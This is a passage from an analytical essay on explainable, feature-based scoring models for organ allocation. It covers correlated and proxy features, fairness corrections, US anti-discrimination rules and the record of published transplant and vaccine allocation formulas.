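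P4 counted life years gained only for patients without dependents. Suppose that, for someone like P4, gaining an extra decade of life raises a patient's chance of being chosen by 30 percentage points if the patient has no dependents and by zero otherwise. The average effect is 10 points in a survey where a third of patients have no dependents, and 18 points at a hospital where 60% have none, even though the person's judgments are identical in both cases. Neither average matches the effect for any individual patient, which is either 30 points or zero.

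Reweighting the answers to match the hospital's patients would correct the average, and de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend using a realistic mix. For explanations, it is better to model the interaction, so that a patient without dependents learns how much a decade counted for someone in her position. A survey that copied the hospital's mix exactly would also copy its correlations, so realism does conflict with keeping the features independent.

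### Counting one consideration twice

Almost all participants in the preliminary kidney survey accepted both age and life expectancy as relevant. The editing step in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method removes redundant descriptions, but age and life expectancy are different features, so both could stay on the list.

When researchers estimate the weights for age and life expectancy together from the same choices, the score need not count anything twice. Double counting can occur when someone combines weights from separate surveys. Suppose participants in one survey are told patients' ages but not their life expectancies, and researchers estimate a weight of 0.8 for being ten years younger, entirely because participants assume the younger patient would gain eight more years of life. In another survey, participants are told how many years each patient would gain, and the estimated weight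 is 0.1 per year. A hospital that used both weights in one formula would add 1.6 to the score of a patient who was ten years younger and would gain eight more years, instead of 0.8. If each year of waiting counts for 0.2, the younger patient's advantage would offset eight years on the waiting list instead of four.

Respondents can also double count features themselves. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed gave a patient one point for each feature in that patient's favour. If a survey listed age, life expectancy and current health, they might give a young patient three points for what is largely one advantage. The fitted model would correctly describe their choices, and the letter would list three reasons. Researchers could test for this by showing some participants only life expectancy and others all three features, then checking whether young patients did better with the longer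 list.

### Remedies, judged by the letter

Statisticians have several standard treatments for correlated features. Most of them aim at stable predictions, so they need a separate test for explanations. Suppose that a hospital has only its past decisions to go on, and that the surgeon really gives age and life years equal weight. The healthy 70-year-old and the typical 65-year-old ought to tie:

| Remedy | Result | What the hospital can tell the loser |
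|---|---|---|
| Drop age | The 70-year-old wins | The other patient would gain two more years |
| Drop life years | The 65-year-old wins | The other patient is five years younger |
| Merge the two | Tie | Nothing about age or life years separately |
| Penalise large weights | Depends on the penalty | Weights that partly reflect the penalty |
| Report the range of good models | Undecided | Past decisions do not settle the case |

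Dropping one of two features works well when both measure the same quantity. The study of concrete gives the example of curing time in days and in hours, where removing one loses nothing. Age and life years are different quantities, and removing one transfers its influence to the other. If the surgeon's true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the modeller drops age, the weight for life years rises to about 0.98. The letter would overstate how much life years mattered to her and leave out age. The variance inflation factor cannot show which feature to drop, because with two features it is the same for both. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* recommends choosing by clinical understanding where possible. In a moral model, the choice is also a moral one because it determines which reason patients are given.

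Merging the features into a single "expected future" score gives a stable weight and, in this case, the right result. But the merged score would also produce a tie if the surgeon cared only about life years, and the 70-year-old would then lose an advantage she meant him to have. He also could not tell whether to dispute the forecast or the use of his age.

Penalties, which statisticians call regularisation, come in two common forms. One adds up the squares of the weights. That sum is 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but only 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty pulls correlated features towards equal weights, however the surgeon weighs them. The other adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which come to 1 in both cases. This penalty doesn't favour either model, and in practice it often keeps one feature and sets the other to zero because of chance variation in the data. A patient might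 then be told that his age had not counted, when a slightly different sample of past decisions would have given him the opposite message.

Of these remedies, only reporting the range of good models shows the patient the uncertainty. The typical 65-year-old who lost to a typical 45-year-old could learn that every good model favoured the younger patient, but that no one could tell from the records whether age or life years had mattered more. Averaging the models would hide that uncertainty. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged their models' explanations. For 43 of them, the averaged list of genes mixed the findings of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any single model they had fitted. Likewise, averaging the life-years model and the youth model would tie the 70-year-old with the 65-year-old, although neither model does.

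For the 70-year-old, an honest range would be too wide to decide between the two patients. The hospital could resolve this by asking the surgeon to choose between them, and between other invented pairs in which the older patient has more to gain. Her answers would make it possible to separate the weights, which her past decisions could not do.

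## When a permitted feature stands in for a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a property, such as race, sex or religion, on which law or widely shared morality forbids basing the decision. A permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy for it. Through a proxy, a model can treat racial groups differently even if race is not one of its inputs. Real patients' race may be correlated with how long they have waited, how healthy they are and where they live. Researchers can invent patients whose features are uncorrelated, but these patients have no race unless the researchers assign one.

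Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would withhold race from survey participants and the model, but they accept that its indirect influence, for example through postcodes, will be hard to detect and remove completely. They propose comparing the probability that a black patient gets a kidney with the probability that a white patient does, "other features being equal", and correcting the AI for any difference. They therefore concede that the system as a whole must use data on race, even if the part that scores patients does not.

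### Which features to hold equal

An invented case shows what the comparison can find. The model that scored A and B counts 0.2 for each year on the waiting list. Suppose that patients belong to two groups of equal size and need kidneys equally badly, but those in group 2 have poorer access to specialists and join the list two years later. One patient from each group lost kidney function six years ago. The patient from group 1 joined the list after one year and has waited five. The patient from group 2 joined after three years and has waited three. They are otherwise alike, so for the patient from group 2:

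s = 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4

P(the group 2 patient is chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.40

If the hospital's surgeons choose as the model predicts, group 2 patients will get the kidney in about 40% of such pairs. If the hospital always follows the higher score, group 2 patients will never get it. Either way, the hospital can truthfully tell each group 2 patient who loses that she had waited two years less.

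Whether the comparison reveals this gap depends on what the researchers hold equal:

| Held equal | Group 2's share of kidneys, if surgeons choose as predicted |
|---|---|
| All four features in the model, including years on the list | 50% |
| Years since kidney failure and every feature except years on the list | 40% |
| Only years since kidney failure, if group 2 patients would also gain five fewer years of life | 29% |

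The 50% in the top row is not evidence that the hospital treats the groups fairly. The model does not take race as an input, so it must give two patients with the same four features the same score. Any model without race as an input would pass this version of the test, even if group 2 did very badly under that model.

The strict version is still useful for judging people. A surgeon who sees her patients may favour one of two whose files are identical, and the comparison would reveal this. If researchers hold the medical features equal and vary the postcodes, it can also reveal the effect of postcodes. But someone has to decide which features to hold equal. Holding waiting time equal implies that a patient has no complaint about having joined the waiting list late, while letting it vary implies that she should not lose the kidney because she joined late through no fault of her own. More data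 will not settle this disagreement, because it is a moral one.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg appear to lean towards leaving it free, since they think a short wait may count less against patients who had worse doctors. Yet almost all of their participants accepted waiting time as a feature. Their test could therefore require correcting a feature that had passed every stage of their survey.

### Postcodes, waiting times and forecasts

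A patient's postcode might be relevant only as a clue to which group she belongs to. Suppose a prejudiced surgeon in effect subtracts 0.5 from the score of every patient in racial group 2, so that these patients are chosen in only 38% of otherwise equal pairings with patients outside the group. A modeller fits a model to the surgeon's past decisions, leaving out race but keeping the postcode. Half of the patients live in the north of the city, where 80% are in group 2, and half live in the south, where 20% are. The surgeon's average penalty is then 0.4 in the north and 0.1 in the south, so the model gives living in the north a weight of about −0.3.

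Under this model, group 2 patients are chosen in about 46% of otherwise equal pairs. Hiding race has reduced the bias, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expected. But the model also penalises group 1 patients in the north, even though the surgeon had no prejudice against them. The modeller loses nothing by deleting the postcode, unless distance from the hospital affects the condition of the kidney on arrival.

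Deleting the feature might not be enough, because its influence passes to whatever is correlated with it. Suppose that waiting time is now the only feature that differs between the groups, and that it has a standard deviation of two years within each group. The weight for a year of waiting would then rise from 0.20 to about 0.25. A fifth of the new weight would be prejudice against group 2, but the hospital would describe it as waiting time in its letters. A survey about invented patients avoids this problem if participants cannot guess any patient's race from the descriptions.

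Life years gained can favour group 1 without prejudice or error. Poverty and worse medical care may have left group 2 patients with other illnesses, so they really would gain fewer years from a transplant. Deleting the feature would remove this advantage, but the hospital would no longer know which patients would benefit more from a kidney. Any injustice happened before these patients needed a kidney, and the hospital has to decide whether to make up for it when allocating kidneys.

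A forecast can also be less accurate for one group than for the other. If the medical model predicts two years too few for everyone in group 2, those patients lose 0.2, as much as a year of waiting. Another error can disadvantage the patients with the most to gain while leaving the group's average forecast correct. Suppose that patients in both groups would gain 12 years on average, but the forecast for group 2 captures only half of each patient's difference from that average. A group 2 patient who would gain 20 years gets a forecast of 16 and loses 0.4. A patient in the same group who would gain 4 years gets a forecast of 8 and benefits by the same amount.

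Comparing patients with equal forecasts would not reveal either error, because the forecasts themselves are wrong. The hospital would have to compare the forecasts with how long patients later lived, but it can observe survival with a transplant only in patients who receive one. Measurement has also caused disputes in practice, notably over a race term in formulas for estimating kidney function.

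Waiting time could be either unequal between the groups or badly measured, depending on why people count it. If they think it fair to serve whoever has waited longest, as some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees did, the records for group 2 are accurate and the groups are unequal. If they count it as a measure of suffering, the records are two years short for everyone in group 2. The weight would be 0.2 in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell from it whether to fix the measurement or address an inequality.

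### Corrections that change the weights

Suppose the hospital decides that it is unjust for group 2 to win only 40% of the pairs and wants it to win half. The most direct correction is to add 0.4 to the score of everyone in group 2. The four weights would keep their meaning, but the hospital would be using race openly, and it would have to list the other patient's group as a reason in its letter to a group 1 patient who lost.

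The hospital could instead lower the weight for waiting. At 0.1 per year, group 2 would win 45% of the pairs, and at zero it would win half. But the lower weight would also apply to patients in the same group, where there is no gap between groups to correct. At 0.1, a group 2 patient who had waited four years longer than another would have an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The letters would list the weight as 0.1 per year, although the survey respondents' weight was 0.2 and the hospital had halved it to narrow the gap between groups.

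Computer scientists have developed methods that find such adjustments automatically. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call them disparate learning processes. These methods use the protected attribute to choose weights that make outcomes more equal, but the finished model does not receive that attribute when it makes a decision. The appeal is that the model treats people with the same permitted features alike while producing similar results for each group.

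Lipton and colleagues tested one of these methods on 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women. The method made the hiring rates nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to have been hired before.

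Hair length is an easy example, so the researchers also used the records of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate. The researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections, then trained models on the altered records. An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men, and the fairness method raised this to 77.6%. In doing so, it changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

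The method had to infer applicants' gender from features such as country of origin and field of interest. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, a later article (2020), points out that it therefore favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This would put women in male-dominated fields at a disadvantage, which could deepen the inequality the method was meant to reduce.

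Something similar could happen with kidneys. Suppose that group 2 patients have half a dependent more on average than group 1 patients. At 0.4 per dependent, this gives them an average advantage of 0.2, which makes up half of what they lose on waiting time. A method that cannot use race when it scores patients could make up the rest by doubling the weight for dependents to 0.8. The average scores of the two groups would then be equal. But a group 2 patient with no dependents, competing with a group 1 patient who has one, would be worse off than before:

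| | With the respondents' weight | With the adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two years less on the list | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One dependent fewer | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Total | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Probability that she is chosen | 31% | 23% |

Her letter would say that the other patient's dependent had counted 0.8. That accurately describes the hospital's calculation, but she would naturally also read it as a judgment about how much dependents matter, and nobody made that judgment. The respondents set the figure at 0.4. The hospital added another 0.4 to compensate her group for joining the list late. She had also joined late, but the compensation went to the other patient.

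Lipton and colleagues likewise write that when a method changes a model to balance groups, it is not clear what the resulting probabilities "actually signify". They would rather have a model estimate as accurately as it can, then have decision-makers apply a different cut-off to each group. They prove that, for any given pair of group acceptance rates, no method that ignores the protected attribute at decision time can be more accurate than this, though the proof assumes complete knowledge of how the data arise. With the real applicants, separate cut-offs brought women's admission rate to nearly 100% of men's, and accuracy was less than one percentage point below the fairness method's.

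The hospital would do this by keeping the four weights unchanged and adding 0.4 for group 2 as a separate item. Patients could then see how much each feature mattered to the respondents and how much the hospital had adjusted the result. So an adjustment for group balance can preserve the explanation, but only if the hospital uses race when it decides and says so in the letter.

### When the list leaves out something relevant

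Developers might also create unfairness by making the list of features short enough to read. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged applicants who write well lose a way to show it. If disadvantaged applicants write weaker essays on average because their schools had less money, the college also has a new reason to consider an applicant's background, because it helps predict the quality of the unread essay.

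They prove that this happens generally under certain assumptions:

- Each person has a true value, such as the years she would gain, which depends on her features and not on her group.
- The higher the value of a set of features, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it. This must hold at every level, not only on average.
- No two different sets of people have the same average value by coincidence.
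- A simple model sorts people into pools by fixing some features and ignoring others, and scores everyone in a pool at the pool's true average. At least one pool contains people of different value.
- Places go to people in order of score. Efficiency is the average value of those selected, and equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

Under these assumptions, every simple model has an alternative that does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places. The alternative may use group membership. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that if a model ignores groups and pools people of different value, adding group membership makes it more efficient and less equitable.

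Suppose a hospital has 20 kidneys and 100 patients without heart disease, 50 from each group. Those without diabetes would gain 16 years and those with it 10. In group 1, 40 patients are free of diabetes, compared with 20 in group 2. To keep its model short, the hospital looks only at heart disease, so all 100 patients get the same score and it draws lots:

| Rule | Average years gained | Group 2's expected share |
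|---|---|---|
| Heart disease only | 13.6 | 50% |
| Heart disease and group | 14.8 | 0% |
| Heart disease and diabetes | 16 | 33% |
| Group 2 patients without diabetes first | 16 | 100% |

Under the short model, the 20 healthiest patients in group 2 cannot show that they would gain more than average. The hospital also has a reason to use race, because group 1 patients would gain 14.8 years on average and group 2 patients 12.4. A hospital that cared only about total years would therefore give every kidney to group 1. If the hospital had recorded diabetes, knowing a patient's race would not have improved its predictions.

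The table also shows that the theorem guarantees little for group 2. If the hospital adds diabetes to the model without using race, the average gain rises, but group 2's share falls from half to a third. The rule that improves on the short model in both average gain and group 2's share does so by putting group 2 patients ahead of group 1 patients who would gain just as much. Kleinberg and Mullainathan count any increase in the disadvantaged group's share as an improvement in equity, so giving that group all 20 kidneys would qualify, though few hospitals would call it fair.

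The theorem applies only loosely to feature-based moral models. A weighted sum need not score each pool at its true average, and the condition about disadvantage would fail if group 2 patients had shorter waits but more dependents. Leaving out a feature with no bearing on the decision does no harm, because the patients it separates do not differ in value. The danger arises when a hospital accepts that thirteen features matter but uses only four so that patients can follow the letter. This simplification harms, among others, patients in the disadvantaged group who would have done well on the omitted features. A deep network that used the whole file might detect the diabetes and avoid the loss of years, but if it did not use race, it would still give group 2 only a third of the kidneys.

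### Finding a proxy and redefining it

Defenders of feature-based models can reply that people are able to see a suspect feature and change it. The letters alone won't reveal the problem, since each group 2 patient learns only that she waited less, which is true. Somebody has to collect the results and compare the groups. But once the hospital has done that, a weighted sum lets it divide the gap exactly among the features. If group 2 patients also had five fewer years to gain and half a dependent more on average, the result would look like this:

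| Feature | Group 2's average minus group 1's | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Years on the list | −2 | −0.4 |
| Life years gained | −5 | −0.5 |
| Dependents | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Drinks per day | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | **−0.7** |

The table gives the hospital two things to investigate, though it does not show which of these differences is unjust. If the hospital found that group 2 patients join the list late, it could count years since kidney failure instead of years on the list. The two patients whose kidneys failed six years ago would then tie. The hospital could score patients without knowing their race, and a letter telling them that each year since kidney failure counted 0.2 would not be misleading.

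The hospital would, however, have to ask survey participants about the new feature rather than assume it deserves the old weight. Respondents who valued waiting because they think patients should be served in the order they joined the list never said that each year of illness should count 0.2. The new feature may also put group 2 at a disadvantage. If doctors diagnose kidney failure a year later in that group too, its patients will still score 0.2 lower and win only 45% of otherwise equal pairs.

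If the hospital used a deep network that reads whole files, it could measure the gap between groups just as easily, because that requires only the outcomes. Tracing the gap to its source would be harder. A file can suggest a patient's race through her surname, the name of her clinic, a note about an interpreter or a combination of details that nobody would think to check. The hospital could delete the clinic's name and run the network again, but the network might get the same information from the rest of the file.

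An auditor can also test how well a second model guesses a patient's group from the information the first model uses. Lipton and colleagues did this for the master's applicants. Given a random woman and a random man, their model rated the woman as more likely to be female 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test could be run on a network's internal numbers. A high score would show that those numbers contained information about race, but not whether the network used it or which words it came from. Lipton and colleagues also cite research on finding proxies in systems that nobody can read, so there is some hope of finding them in a network.

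Named features help most when a model needs repair. The hospital can replace years on the list with years since kidney failure and tell everyone what it has done. A network that has spread the same information over thousands of numbers has no comparable entry to replace. Its developers could retrain it to produce more equal results, but they would risk the shift of weight that Lipton and colleagues describe, and they would have no list of feature weights in which to notice it. However, a network that read the whole file might already have been using the date of kidney failure, whereas the four-feature model could not count it until somebody thought to add it.

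### What American rules require

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any automated or non-automated tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes formulas, calculators and eligibility tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. A weighted sum that a hospital used to choose transplant recipients would therefore probably count, even if someone worked it out on paper.

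The regulation prohibits hospitals from discriminating through the use of such tools. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

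These duties are poorly suited to proxies. Age is on the list, so a hospital would have to identify and examine a model that used it, although almost all participants in the preliminary kidney survey wanted age counted. Years on the waiting list do not measure race, so the duty to identify tools would not cover their use, even though they produced the whole gap between the two groups in the invented hospital. Only the general ban on discrimination could apply, depending on whether unequal results count as discrimination when nobody intended them.

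That question became harder to answer on 23 July 2026, when HHS announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ended liability for unintended unequal effects, known as disparate impact, under its Title VI regulations. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so they now have effectively no recourse under that law. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines what the change could mean for racial and ethnic disparities in health.

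The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge notes, so it did not repeal § 92.210. A court had also struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and* (2026) describes them as extending sex discrimination to gender identity. The three duties concerning decision tools therefore appear to remain in force. But Section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds and means of enforcement from Title VI and other civil rights laws, so a hospital could argue that the narrower reading of racial discrimination now applies to its tools as well. If that argument succeeded, the hospital in the invented case could leave its model unchanged.

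The change also affects which corrections a hospital can safely make. According to LeadingAge, one of the provisions HHS removed had let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were underserving. HHS said that its old rules had encouraged "racial balancing". A hospital that added 0.4 to the score of everyone in one racial group would now run a serious risk of being accused of intentional discrimination, even though this is the correction that does not distort the model's weights. Counting years since kidney failure applies one rule to every patient and carries much less of that risk. The Section 1557 regulation still permits "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation in a health programme.

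## What published allocation formulas have shown in use

Transplant authorities have ranked patients by published formulas for more than twenty years. Most of these formulas came from committees or from statistical fits to medical outcomes such as survival, and hardly any came from surveys of moral judgments. Their record is therefore evidence about what happens when people can read a formula, but not about whether the survey method of Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg finds the right features and weights.

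### A race multiplier inside a waiting time

In the United States, a kidney patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, falls to 20. Laboratories calculate eGFR from the patient's blood creatinine, age and sex, and for years they also used race. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, one of the most common, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their data had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine.

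Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the equation gives both of them 18 before the multiplier. The white patient qualifies, but the multiplier raises the Black patient's result to 20.9, so she will not qualify until the figure before the multiplier falls to about 17.3. If that figure falls by two points a year, she starts to earn waiting time about 16 months later than a white patient with the same blood tests. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes this delay as one way the race term may have kept Black patients off the waiting list.

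The rules that ranked patients counted years of waiting and did not mention race. But the measurement that determined when waiting time began included a multiplier for race. A letter like B's would have listed her years on the list correctly without revealing that multiplier.

Any doctor could have read the race multiplier in the published equation, or in an earlier one from 1999. But doctors disagreed about whether it corrected an error or introduced one, and reading the formula could not settle the question. In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended equations without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that makes the allocation rules, banned race-based equations from 27 July 2022, more than two decades after the 1999 equation.

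Readability was more useful for the repair. From January 2023, OPTN let transplant programmes correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed. According to SRTR (2024), a programme had to document that a candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or lower without it. Waiting time then started from the date of that test. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* explains that programmes had to look for affected candidates themselves, so patients did not need to know they had a claim. One woman, who spoke to Good Morning America, learned that her starting date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

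An OPTN monitoring report recorded 6,103 waiting-time corrections in the first six months, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but OPTN cautioned that they also fell in every other group. A later study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues is better evidence because it compared changes in transplant rates among 181,314 candidates. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that programmes had corrected 21,119 waiting times by June 2025, and that the researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

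Some patients delayed by the race multiplier could not benefit from its correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for a correction. Of these, 109 received one, and 104 lacked the laboratory records that OPTN required. Nine had died, and 26 had left the list for other reasons. Those who received a correction gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time.

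A hospital could redo these calculations because it had the equations and, for some patients, the old blood tests. It could not redo the rest because records were missing, not because the mathematics was difficult. It could also have rerun a deep network on the old blood tests if it had kept the network. However, each patient could check a calculation with three inputs against her own results, which she could not have done with a network.

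### Counting from the start of dialysis

The invented hospital in the previous section narrowed a gap between two racial groups by counting years since kidney failure instead of years on the waiting list. The United States made a similar change to its kidney allocation rules in December 2014. Until then, waiting time for patients on dialysis had counted only from the day a transplant programme listed them. Under the new rules, it counted from their first day of regular dialysis, however late they joined the list.

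The old rule disadvantaged patients whose doctors referred them late. Alexander and Sehgal showed in *Barriers to Cadaveric Renal Transplantation Among Blacks, Women, and the Poor* (1998) that Black patients were less likely than white patients to complete the steps that lead to the list. The rule was one sentence long, and its readers could see that a patient referred late would lose time, but they needed data on referrals to learn who those patients were. The rule changed 16 years after the paper was published.

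After the 2014 rule change, Melanson and colleagues (2017) compared monthly transplant rates in *New Kidney Allocation System Associated With Increased Rates of Transplants Among Black and Hispanic Patients*. The gaps between white patients and Black and Hispanic patients on the list narrowed until they were no longer statistically significant. Some of the early effect came from a backlog of people with many years of dialysis, who moved to the top of the list together. The 2014 rules also changed several other things, so the dialysis date may not explain all of the narrowing.

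A patient can still gain an advantage by joining the list before she needs dialysis, because her waiting time then starts at an eGFR of 20. Access to this advantage is unequal. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure*, which pooled earlier studies, found that the odds of receiving a transplant before dialysis were 54% lower for Black patients than for white patients. The new rule corrected waiting time for patients on dialysis, but it did not credit the time before dialysis when a patient had qualified for the list and her doctors had not added her.

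### Two liver scores

Since 2002, American liver patients have moved up the list according to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. The original formula used three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin measures how well the liver clears waste, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The formula includes creatinine because failing kidneys make death from liver disease more likely. But muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman may have a lower creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. If hers is 1.2 and his is 1.5, she gets 2.1 fewer points (9.57 × ln(1.5 / 1.2)), although she is just as ill.

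The MELD formula did not include sex, and a reader would have had to know some physiology to suspect that it disadvantaged women. In *Disparities in Liver Transplantation Before and After Introduction of the MELD Score*, Moylan and colleagues (2008) used outcome data to measure the disparity. Women on the list were less likely than men to receive a liver within three years and more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant. The formula's use of creatinine was only part of the reason, because small patients also have trouble finding a liver that fits.

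OPTN adopted a revised score, MELD 3.0, in July 2023, 21 years after the first version and 15 years after that study. It adds 1.33 points for women, includes sodium and albumin, and lowers the cap on creatinine. Like the correction in the last section that left the weights readable, the formula adds a separate amount for membership of a group. However, this amount corrects a measurement error rather than compensating for an injustice. It is also an average, so a muscular woman gets the same number of points as a slight one. The new formula also has two interaction terms, and few patients could work it out by hand.

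In *MELD 3.0*, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported how well their revised score and its predecessor rank patients by risk of death. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the revised score reached 0.869 and its predecessor 0.862. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would have seen almost no reason to revise the score.

The British liver score has a different fault. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the national transplant service, began to offer many livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to forecast how long the patient would live with the liver on offer and how long she would live without it. Both forecasts stop at five years, and the score is the difference between them.

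The five-year limit matters most for the young. In an invented example, a patient of 30 and a patient of 60 compete for a liver:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with the transplant | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without it | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score, in years | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Years alive in total, with the transplant | 35 | 15 |

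Under the score, the older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain 33 years from it and the older one 14, because the score leaves out everything after the fifth year. The younger patient also loses points because she is resilient enough to survive longer without a transplant. The result follows from the five-year cutoff in the forecasts, although someone might defend it on the ground that the older patient is in more immediate danger. Few patients would guess from the word "benefit" that the score has such a cutoff.

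In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia and colleagues criticised the score's results for patients with liver cancer. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), they modelled the effect of changing only the patient's age and found that the score put younger patients at a disadvantage. They could do this because the formula was available to them, though a hospital could also test a neural network by changing one input and observing the output. The five-year limit had been public since 2018, but the formula used 28 inputs and two forecasts, so readers could not easily see how much the limit disadvantaged a patient of a given age.

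### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 first doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for its staff, and a committee wrote a formula to decide who should get them. According to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), the staff included more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Only seven of them were on the list to get a dose, though many treated COVID-19 patients every day. The list also included some senior doctors who worked from home.

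Guo and Hao (2020) published Stanford's vaccine allocation formula in MIT Technology Review, in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*. The formula added points for age, for the rate of infection in a person's job and department, and for state guidelines, but not for contact with infected patients. Points rose steadily with age, and people under 25 or over 65 got extra points, which most residents missed because they are between those ages. Residents also rotate through departments, so they had no fixed location for which the formula could give them points.

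This formula was about as short as the model that scored A and B, and anyone who knew how residents work could have seen each of its faults. If the committee had given it to a few residents beforehand, they would probably have asked which department to enter. Instead, residents noticed the problem only when they saw who was on the list. They protested within days, and Stanford apologised and changed its plan. Some managers blamed the algorithm, although the committee had chosen every item in it.

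The speed depended more on the people affected than on the mathematics. The residents were doctors who worked in the same buildings and could compare notes and confront the people in charge. Most patients on a national waiting list never meet, and each sees only her own result.

### When the target is wrong

A formula may have sound features and weights and still predict the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives extra care to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm's developers left race out and trained it to predict what each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

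Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs fairly accurately for both groups, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If the hospital had enrolled equally ill patients equally often, the Black share of those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

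To find this, the researchers needed only the scores, the patients' race and separate measures of their health, not the algorithm's weights. Reading the weights would not have helped much, because a short, readable formula fitted to the same costs would have had the same fault. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a mixture of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

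The cost algorithm and a model of moral judgments measure different things, but a hospital could make the same mistake if it fitted a moral model to a surgeon's past decisions. The hospital's letters would then present her past decisions as her views about what was right.

### Continuous distribution

Of the formulas now in use, the closest to a feature-based moral model is the one that ranks American patients waiting for lung transplants. OPTN introduced it in March 2023 as the first stage of a plan called continuous distribution, which OPTN (2025) describes as considering all of a candidate's attributes at once. Older rules sort patients into classes, for example by distance from the donor's hospital, and rank them within each class. A patient just outside a boundary can therefore rank below a much less urgent patient just inside it. Continuous distribution replaces the boundaries with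 one sum, the composite allocation score.

HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights. HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

| Attribute | Share of points from 2023 | Share after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list over one year | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Expected survival after transplant over five years | 25 | 23.6111 |
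| Biology that makes donors hard to match: blood group, antibodies, height | 15 | 14.1666 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Efficiency of placement, including distance | 10 | 15 |

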